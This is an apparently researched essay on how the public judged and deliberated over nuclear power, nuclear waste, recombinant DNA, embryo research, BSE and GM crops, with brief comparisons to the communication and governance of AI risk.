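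The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and freeze crops far from the fighting, an effect they called nuclear winter. Sagan described it in a Sunday newspaper magazine on 30 October 1983, almost two months before their paper appeared in the journal *Science*. Other researchers soon calculated a milder cooling, which some called a nuclear autumn, and the dispute gave opponents a reason to accuse Sagan of putting publicity before review. More recent models have again produced severe effects.

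On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched "The Day After", a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Campaigners hoped it would turn people against the arms race, and some conservatives feared it would. A team at George Washington University, led by William Adams, surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on arms policy. The most likely reason is that most viewers already knew nuclear war would be terrible, and the film did not show how to prevent one. Weeks of advance publicity may also have changed some minds before the first survey. Similarly, a majority of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the AI incidents of 2026, and the incidents did not measurably raise that share.

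The film's most important viewer was President Reagan, who saw it early and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He first concluded that the country needed both a deterrent and every effort to avoid war, which was already his policy. The nuclear freeze never became policy, but Reagan later signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. Historians can't isolate the film's part in the treaty, because Reagan had also attended military briefings on nuclear war in the autumn he saw the film, and a new Soviet leader had taken office before the treaty was signed.

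### Dread, unfamiliarity and nuclear power

Experts and the public disagreed about nuclear power more than about almost any other technology. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, and he summarised the results in *Perception of Risk* (1987).

| | Rank given by members of the League of Women Voters | Rank given by experts |
|---|---|---|
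| Nuclear power | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 5 |
| X-rays | 22 | 7 |

The groups were small, with 40 people from the League and 15 experts in risk assessment. The lay people all came from one city in Oregon. College students also ranked nuclear power first, but members of a business club ranked it eighth.

To check whether the public overestimated how many people nuclear power kills, the researchers asked for the number of deaths in an average year. The League's typical estimate was 20, lower than the technical estimate of 100. But when the researchers asked how much worse a disastrous year would be, the typical answer was about 100 times, or some 2,000 deaths.

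To find out what else people had in mind, Slovic's team had them rate each hazard on qualities such as how new it was, how well scientists understood it and whether exposure was voluntary. Many of these ratings were correlated, so the researchers could reduce them to two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair, and unfamiliarity was high for those that were new, invisible and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored very high on both. Lay people thought hazards that scored higher on dread were riskier and wanted them regulated more, whereas the experts' rankings mostly followed annual deaths.

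Slovic concluded that lay people sometimes lack facts but have a richer idea of risk than experts do. Suppose one power source kills 100 people every year, and another usually kills nobody but has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 50,000. The second kills half as many people on average, 50 a year, but it is not necessarily a mistake to prefer the first. Someone may think that losing a whole city is worse than losing the same number of people one by one across a country, because it also destroys the schools, firms and families that would help survivors recover.

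Values can't explain everything, though. Even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, coal causes hundreds of times as many deaths as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Someone who opposes a reactor without knowing this may end up with a coal plant she would not have chosen. Researchers could test which explanation fits by telling people the figures and asking again whether they oppose the reactor. Those who change their minds had lacked a fact, and the rest probably weigh the risks differently or distrust whoever supplied the figures.

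The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has also argued that dread and unfamiliarity explain much less than Slovic's results suggest. They predict a group's average rating of a hazard well, but are much worse at explaining why one person fears nuclear power and her neighbour does not.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported that October.

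The commission found that officials had contradicted each other for days. On the first morning the state's lieutenant governor told reporters that everything was under control, and hours later he complained that the company had given him conflicting information. Two days later a helicopter measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above a chimney. Federal officials near Washington thought people outside the plant might be receiving that much, and recommended an evacuation that staff at the plant thought unnecessary. The governor eventually advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and many thousands of others also left. Federal experts then warned that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, but later concluded that it couldn't because there was no oxygen to burn it.

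Kemeny's commission found no systematic cover-up. Officials were often confused themselves, neither the company nor the regulator had planned how to inform the public, and many reporters did not know enough to ask the right questions. The coverage was not especially sensational, and contained more reassuring statements than alarming ones. The commission also concluded that the main health effect was mental distress, because so little radiation had escaped. Clearer statements might have prevented some of this distress, but officials could not have been clear about what they did not yet know. They could have named one spokesman to say which facts were uncertain.

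Support for building more reactors fell after the accident, but American orders had already collapsed, mainly because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Bad communication therefore did not by itself end the industry's expansion.

### Who could refuse nuclear waste

Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most specialists want to bury it deep underground. Finland and Sweden found communities that agreed to take it, but the United States did not.

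Finnish law gives the local council an absolute veto. The council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 in January 2000 to accept a nuclear waste repository, and the nuclear companies have since built one there. In Sweden the waste company studied several municipalities. Voters in two, Storuman and Malå, rejected the project in the 1990s, and the company left. Two others competed for it, and the council of the winner, Östhammar, gave its final approval in 2020. The Swedish government can override a refusal in exceptional cases but has never done so.

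In 1982 the U.S. Congress planned to compare several sites for burying nuclear waste. In 1987 it told the Energy Department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Nevada's governor vetoed the project in 2002, as the law allowed, and Congress overrode him three months later. The state kept fighting the project, and the Obama administration stopped the work after the government had spent about $15 billion.

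The right to refuse seems to have made agreement easier, perhaps because residents could listen to the waste company without fearing that it was too late to say no. It also gave the company a strong reason to answer their questions. But Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear plants, so residents knew the industry and many worked in it, which may also explain their agreement. The comparison with Yucca Mountain is also imperfect because officials in the surrounding county mostly supported the repository, while the state opposed it. Whether the host community agreed therefore depends on which of the two counts as the host.

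### Where the comparison with AI holds

People knew what the atomic bomb could do because it had destroyed two cities. AI has caused real incidents, but none has shown that it could cause human extinction, and such a demonstration would come too late to act on. Public warnings about extinction therefore have to rely on argument. The atomic scientists needed argument only when they discussed what governments should do about the bomb, and that was the part of their message that the fewest people took in.

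In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the factories, so Congress could settle with a single law who controlled them. Private companies own frontier AI and many of its secrets. Eisenhower could have published the size of the stockpile, but it was Anthropic, not an elected official, that chose to cut most of the key evidence from METR's report. However, companies and universities have published a great deal about how language models work, while nuclear physicists could go to prison for explaining too much.

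Nuclear waste policy is harder to copy for AI. A town can refuse to host a waste repository or a data centre, but no town's refusal would stop a company from training a model.

The atomic scientists largely agreed about the physics, and they soon learned whether their main forecast was right. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. In *One World or None*, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said a determined country could do it in about five. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But Bethe and Seitz were predicting how quickly one country could repeat what another had already done. Nobody has built superintelligence, so AI forecasters have no example to work from, and they disagree about far more than the date.

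Most people have never handled plutonium, but almost a billion use general-purpose AI. If Slovic is right that unfamiliarity makes a hazard seem riskier, daily use should make AI seem safer, regardless of what the most capable systems can do. American surveys don't clearly show this, since daily users are about as worried as everyone else. Using a chatbot may make people more familiar with the chatbot, but not with AI agents or the companies that release them.

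## Gene technology: public inquiries, citizen boards and the dispute over GM crops

Genetic engineering alarmed people before it had harmed anyone, so the first arguments about it, like those about superintelligence, were about a danger nobody could demonstrate. Over the next thirty years, governments tried several ways of involving non-specialists in decisions about genes, embryos and food, with very different results.

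### What scientists settled at Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They usually put the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copies the molecule each time it divides. *E. coli* lives in the human gut. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) describes how a scientist objected in 1971 to a colleague's plan to insert into *E. coli* a virus that causes tumours in some animals. The scientist feared that the hybrid might escape and spread a new disease, and the colleague gave up the experiment.

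In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked researchers to postpone the most dangerous experiments until a conference could take place. It met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* reports 153 participants, all invited. Apart from 16 journalists and four lawyers, they were all scientists, mostly American molecular biologists.

The participants decided that research should resume with two kinds of barrier, stricter for riskier experiments. Physical containment ranged from P1 laboratories, the least restrictive, to P4, the most restrictive. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Berg (1995) admits that few data supported the decision and that some of the more notable participants openly opposed it. On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most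 American biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on these ideas.

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, points out that the scientists at Asilomar discussed how the research should proceed, not whether it should, and that nobody suggested giving the surrounding towns a say. They also set aside the ethics of altering human genes and the possibility that somebody might deliberately build a dangerous organism. The scientists deserve credit for pausing their own work, which few professions have done. But their careers depended on the experiments they were judging, and Park and Thacher note that most of the panel that wrote the NIH guidelines already used the technique or planned to.

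### How the Cambridge board worked

In February 1976 Harvard University placed a notice in the classified section of a local newspaper in Cambridge, Massachusetts, announcing a public meeting about a laboratory renovation. According to Scheffler, the notice mentioned tumours and viruses but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. In June another newspaper ran the cover story "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting with the university for years.

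Vellucci called a hearing. In the recording transcribed in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations such as NIH and P3, because most people in the room were laypeople. His request was a simple remedy for the curse of knowledge. After a second hearing, on 7 July, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium and set up a review board.

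The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents with no stake in the research to sit on the citizen board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two other designs. If he appointed supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens, he thought the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. A panel of scientists would be no better, because the scientists were the ones disagreeing and he doubted he could find any without a settled view.

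Sullivan picked the members himself, whereas the members of a mini-public are drawn by lot. Some were arguably not laypeople. They included a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, a nun who worked for a hospital's board and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. Another member, the Tufts University professor Sheldon Krimsky, was close to Science for the People, a left-wing group that had criticised Harvard's plan. The city's acting health commissioner gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, leaving eight voting members.

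They had to decide whether P3 experiments might harm public health in Cambridge. They could hire consultants, request the universities' safety reports and inspect the laboratory plans. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. By comparison, the British parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed on AI were offered 45 minutes. The board also cross-examined experts for and against the research, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, so it heard informed objections to each side's claims.

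Krimsky's account, which Park and Thacher print, shows how board members who could not check the biology still learned something from the experts. The members noticed that many assurances of safety rested on analogies, evolutionary theory or a few experiments under ideal conditions. They could see that nobody had tested the assurances properly without knowing whether they were true. Goldman thinks novices can use this sort of indirect evidence, although the members needed months to gather it.

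The board had said that the research should be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". According to The Economist's *One city's concern*, it concluded that neither the risks nor the benefits were properly known. It still decided unanimously that the research could go ahead if the universities took extra precautions, so it can't have applied its standard literally.

The most important precaution was to require a weakened strain of *E. coli*, known as EK2, for every P3 experiment, as a second barrier if bacteria escaped from the laboratory. To use made-up numbers, if bacteria escaped in one year out of 100 and the weakened strain survived one escape in 100, a surviving escape would happen about once in 10,000 years, as long as the two failures were independent. The board could recommend this precaution without deciding which scientists were right about the danger.

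### What the council did, and what came afterwards

On 7 February 1977 the council passed the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. Even Vellucci voted for them after his amendment to ban the research failed, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train all staff, check for bacteria escaping into workers' intestines and report unusual illnesses. Each university's safety committee had to include somebody from the community. A new city committee would oversee the work, and a laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

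How strict the rules were depended on the experiment. Time's *Doomsday* called them only slightly stricter than the national ones, while Park and Thacher called them significantly stricter. The city banned experiments that needed more containment than a P3 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. Scheffler quotes the Nobel Prize-winning virologist David Baltimore, who wrote to his provost at MIT that "we need to be cloning now" and complained that he couldn't do experiments the NIH allowed.

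The best evidence that the board did its job well is Dalton's report, in *DNA, Eventually*, that both George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, praised the members' work. Meselson thought the EK2 rule was excessive, however. Krimsky also called the decision sensible, but he helped make it.

Waddell (1990), in *The role of Pathos in the decision-making process*, argues that emotional appeals played a vital part in the board's decision-making and that this need not be a fault. A witness who describes a sick child, for example, may remind members of the harm that a small probability refers to.

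The board's task excluded the ethics of genetic research, although its members wrote in their report that these questions needed much wider discussion. They added that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard from the start, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had concentrated on accidents and ignored bioterrorism. A panel on AI could make the same mistake if its organisers asked only whether a model might escape control, and not how people might misuse it.

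The eight board members learned a lot, but their neighbours did not necessarily do so. When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, a former board member spoke at the hearing as "Mrs. Average Citizen". She said industry was once again coming to "an uninformed population", and that she and her neighbours were very frightened.

Scheffler found that by then the city's committee was running out of members and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the regulations. Biogen helped revive them because it was about to spend millions of dollars and wanted to know what the city would allow. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up on the site after about 200 residents came to a meeting there. It moved to Cambridge in 1982 after a second dispute in Boston.

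No citizens came to oppose Biogen's expansion in Cambridge that year. The rules may have reassured residents, but there are other explanations. Biologists had worked with recombinant DNA for several more years without a known disaster, and the city needed jobs and tax revenue. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that before a hearing Vellucci told him, "I'm going to roast you", but also said he wanted the company in Cambridge. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had their own rules. Cambridge still requires all recombinant DNA work to follow the NIH guidelines, according to the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022).

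### Fourteen days for embryo research

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body. The technique left doctors with spare embryos, and no law covered research on them. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16 people under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Several members were doctors, but Anne McLaren was the only embryologist. In July 1984 the committee recommended that scientists be allowed to study an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under a licence from a new regulator. Three members opposed all embryo research.

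The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about day 15. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is arguably not yet an individual. Other limits were also defensible, such as when the embryo attaches to the womb or when its first nerve cells form. Warnock saw a practical advantage in a number of days, because anyone can count them and a limit based on a stage of development could leave lawyers and scientists arguing for years.

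Publishing this reasoning did not persuade Parliament. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have effectively banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists, doctors and patients then founded a campaign called Progress, and two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority. In April 1990, MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. That year's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made the 14-day limit law and created the regulator, whose chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher.

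The clear limit cannot by itself explain why the second vote went differently, because it was already in Warnock's report when MPs voted for Powell's bill. Between the two votes, MPs heard five more years of explanation and could watch the voluntary authority at work. Days before the second vote, British doctors also announced pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease, which gave MPs a concrete benefit to consider. Because these changes came together, nobody can separate their effects. The votes also reflect the views of MPs, which are only a rough guide to public trust.

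The 14-day limit also barely restricted scientists at first, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Many scientists have since asked for more time, and in 2024 the regulator supported an extension to 28 days. A limit on AI set far above what current models can do would be similarly easy to agree on, but its supporters would not learn how firm it was until a company reached it.

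### Hybrid embryos, mitochondria and the Science Media Centre

Two later disputes give a better idea of what explanation can add, because the limit and the regulator already existed. In 2006 two British teams asked for permission to remove the nuclei from cow eggs and put in human DNA. They wanted to study disease but had too few human eggs. The government proposed a ban that December. The Science Media Centre, which puts reporters in touch with scientists, held briefings where researchers explained the work. Ministers changed their minds in 2007, and in May 2008 MPs voted 336 to 176 against restoring the ban.

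The regulator's 2007 polling suggests that people's views depended on the reason for the research. About a third accepted such embryos when the question gave no medical purpose, but about six in ten did when it mentioned understanding diseases. The second question also presented a benefit, so the difference isn't quite evidence that explanation builds support. A question that mentioned only the objections might have reduced support.

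The Science Media Centre's role was controversial. Andy Williams and Svetlana Gajevic of Cardiff University studied the newspaper coverage and concluded that the scientists' publicity had strongly influenced it. The researchers at the briefings knew the subject better than anybody, but they also had an interest in getting the licences. Their hopes for the method proved too high. The teams struggled to find money for it, and biologists could soon make the cells they needed from adult tissue instead.

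The next dispute was over mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy, and the technique replaces faulty ones with healthy ones from another woman's egg. Newspapers called the result "three-parent babies". The regulator spent several years on scientific reviews and a public consultation before MPs approved the technique in February 2015, by 382 to 128. The regulator then licensed a clinic in Newcastle and considered each patient's case separately. In 2025 doctors there reported the first eight births.

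The regulator probably made these votes easier, because even after a yes vote, somebody outside the laboratory would check every application and could refuse it. But having a regulator does not reliably lead to approval. Germany also held a public inquiry in the 1980s, but banned embryo research in 1990.

### Mad cow disease and official reassurance

A government explanation can also make people less willing to listen to the next one. In November 1986, British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease in cattle. It spread through feed containing the remains of other cattle. A scientific working party led by Richard Southwood reported in 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong.

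Ministers repeated the reassurance more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of the brain disease CJD, most probably from exposure to BSE. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

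An inquiry under the judge Nicholas Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because officials believed the risk was remote. But they were so anxious to prevent panic that they ran what the inquiry called a campaign of reassurance, which it judged a mistake. People felt betrayed when the news changed, and many stopped believing official statements about other risks.

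Reassurance also weakened the government's 1989 ban on using the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, in human food. Slaughterhouse workers and inspectors had heard that beef was safe anyway, so many of them treated the ban as a formality and enforced it poorly. The inquiry recommended that officials admit uncertainty and publish the scientific advice they receive. The later experiments on communicating uncertainty support the first recommendation.

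Southwood's group had no evidence that beef was dangerous, and ministers presented this as evidence that it was safe. The two are easy to confuse when few people have looked for evidence. An official who says that nobody has found a dangerous ability in a new AI model should therefore also say how hard people tried to find one.

### "GM Nation?"

Genetically modified soya reached British shops in 1996, the year the reassurances about BSE collapsed. *The origins of the debate*, a chapter by Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, describes the public discussion that followed as an unprecedented experiment for Britain. It lists BSE among the failures that seem to have shaped attitudes to modified crops, and it also lists the government's wish to regain trust. Shortly before the discussion, the House of Lords had called for more dialogue about science.

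By 2002 most British supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own products, and companies had agreed not to grow GM crops commercially until field trials were over. The government then paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", run by an independent board. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) describes the government's pledge to take account of lay views as well as expert advice, though the government did not promise to follow them.

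Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a feedback form. Events ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003, alongside a scientific review and an economic study, according to GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003). The Independent reported 675 public meetings and 36,557 forms. On 54% of the forms, people said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reported that an overwhelming share of people were uneasy, suspicious or hostile.

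Ipsos' *GM Food* surveyed a more representative sample and found less opposition. Of the 1,363 people interviewed at home between 19 July and 12 September, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Their views were also more mixed than the forms suggested. While 85% thought too little was known about long-term effects on health, 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries.

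Self-selection can easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose that 36% of the country opposes modified food and that opponents are twice as likely as everyone else to fill in a form. Opponents would then supply 72 forms for every 64 from everyone else, or 53% of the total. Collecting more forms doesn't correct this bias. A random sample of 36,557 people would have had a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but that figure doesn't apply to people who chose to respond. The two questions were also worded differently, which may explain some of the gap.

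Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes the official aim of learning the public's views "particularly at the grass roots level". The organisers knew that open meetings are a poor way to do this, so they also recruited 77 people without strong involvement in the issue. These people met in small groups, read about the issue for two weeks and met again. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks but also more willing to accept some benefits. The deficit model would not have predicted the increased worry. The result is only suggestive, however, because there were only 77 participants and no control group.

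The independent evaluators studied the exercise for 12 months. They found the debate innovative but said it did not fully meet its potential and exaggerated the strength of feeling against modified crops, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The debate still got the direction of opinion right, since opponents outnumbered supporters in the Ipsos survey too, by almost three to one.

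The meetings were also badly timed, because the scientific review came out three days after the last one and the field trial results followed in October, so participants discussed the crops without the best evidence about them. However, many of their objections were about companies' profits and the government's motives, and a better explanation of the genetics would not have answered those objections.

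In March 2004 the government said it would judge each crop separately. It opposed growing modified beet and oilseed rape because the trials had found that the way farmers managed them harmed wildlife. It approved one modified maize in principle, with conditions, although most people who filled in the debate's forms had rejected any such crop. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it and blamed the conditions. The trials explain the two refusals at least as well as the debate does, and the debate's participants influenced ministers less than shoppers had already influenced supermarkets.

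### Consensus conferences in Denmark

Denmark had already put a similar question to a much smaller group. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and farming. A panel usually had about 15 lay members, who met for two weekends to study the subject, write their own questions and help choose the experts to answer them. They then questioned the experts in public for a day or two, wrote a report together and read it aloud. The experts could correct factual mistakes in the report but could not change its conclusions.

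Because the panel wrote the questions, it could ask about things the experts had not thought important. But when members have to agree on one report, they may settle on vague wording to avoid an argument, or give in because they are tired.

After the 1987 conference, the Danish parliament decided, as the panel had recommended, that the country's new biotechnology programme should not fund research on genetically modified animals. This is the clearest sign of the conferences' influence, though some politicians may already have wanted the same thing. In a 1998 study, Simon Joss found that the conferences were well known in parliament and had contributed to debates there, but that their direct effect on laws was limited. The Danish government ended the board's public funding in 2011, and the board continues as a private foundation.

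Britain copied the method in 1994. According to Times Higher Education's *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses* (1994), the Science Museum arranged for 16 lay people to question experts on plant biotechnology. The panel gave the technology qualified support, but nine years later "GM Nation?" reported strong hostility. BSE may have changed people's minds in between, but the two exercises also differed in who took part and how long they studied the subject. Neither the museum nor its sponsor, a research council, could decide what farmers were allowed to grow.

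### Six cases side by side

| Case | When the public became involved | Who explained | Power over the decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Hardly at all | Scientists in the field | Scientists shaped the national rules | Research resumed, and the dispute moved to cities |
| Cambridge board, 1976–77 | Before Harvard's laboratory opened | Scientists on both sides | Advised a council that could ban the work | Research continued with extra safeguards |
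| Embryo research, 1982–90 | After the first births, before any law | A mixed committee, then campaigners on both sides | Parliament decided | Research up to 14 days, under a regulator |
| Mad cow disease, 1986–96 | After people had eaten infected beef | A ministry that also looked after farmers | Almost none, except as shoppers | Official reassurance collapsed |
| Danish conference, 1987 | Before the research programme took shape | Experts whom the panel helped to choose | Advised parliament | No funding for work on modified animals |
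| "GM Nation?", 2003 | After modified food reached shops, before commercial planting | An independent board, without the final science review | Ministers promised to take account of it | Partial approval, but no planting |

People may accept a technology when they hear about it early, from independent explainers, and can change the decision. The table seems to support this, but six cases can't prove it. Even if each of the three conditions were simply present or absent, they could combine in eight ways, so six cases couldn't cover them all. These cases are also famous, and people remember the Cambridge board partly because its story turned out well.

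A rival explanation is that the two technologies offered benefits to different people. Embryo research promised children to infertile couples and cures to patients, whereas the first modified crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies. Americans have eaten modified food since the 1990s with no national debate and much less opposition, so public deliberation can't be necessary for acceptance. In Denmark, the panel was involved early and had some influence, but it asked for less research. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of whether deliberation worked, since a well-informed group may have good reasons to reject a technology.

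Hindsight also affects how we judge these cases. If an engineered bacterium had caused an epidemic in 1978, historians would probably describe the Cambridge hearings as a warning against relying on amateurs, even though the board's members would have heard the same witnesses and reasoned in the same way. The towns around Boston could provide a fairer test, because ninety of them adopted rules at different times. A researcher could compare how much opposition new laboratories met before and after each town's hearings, and in similar towns that held none.
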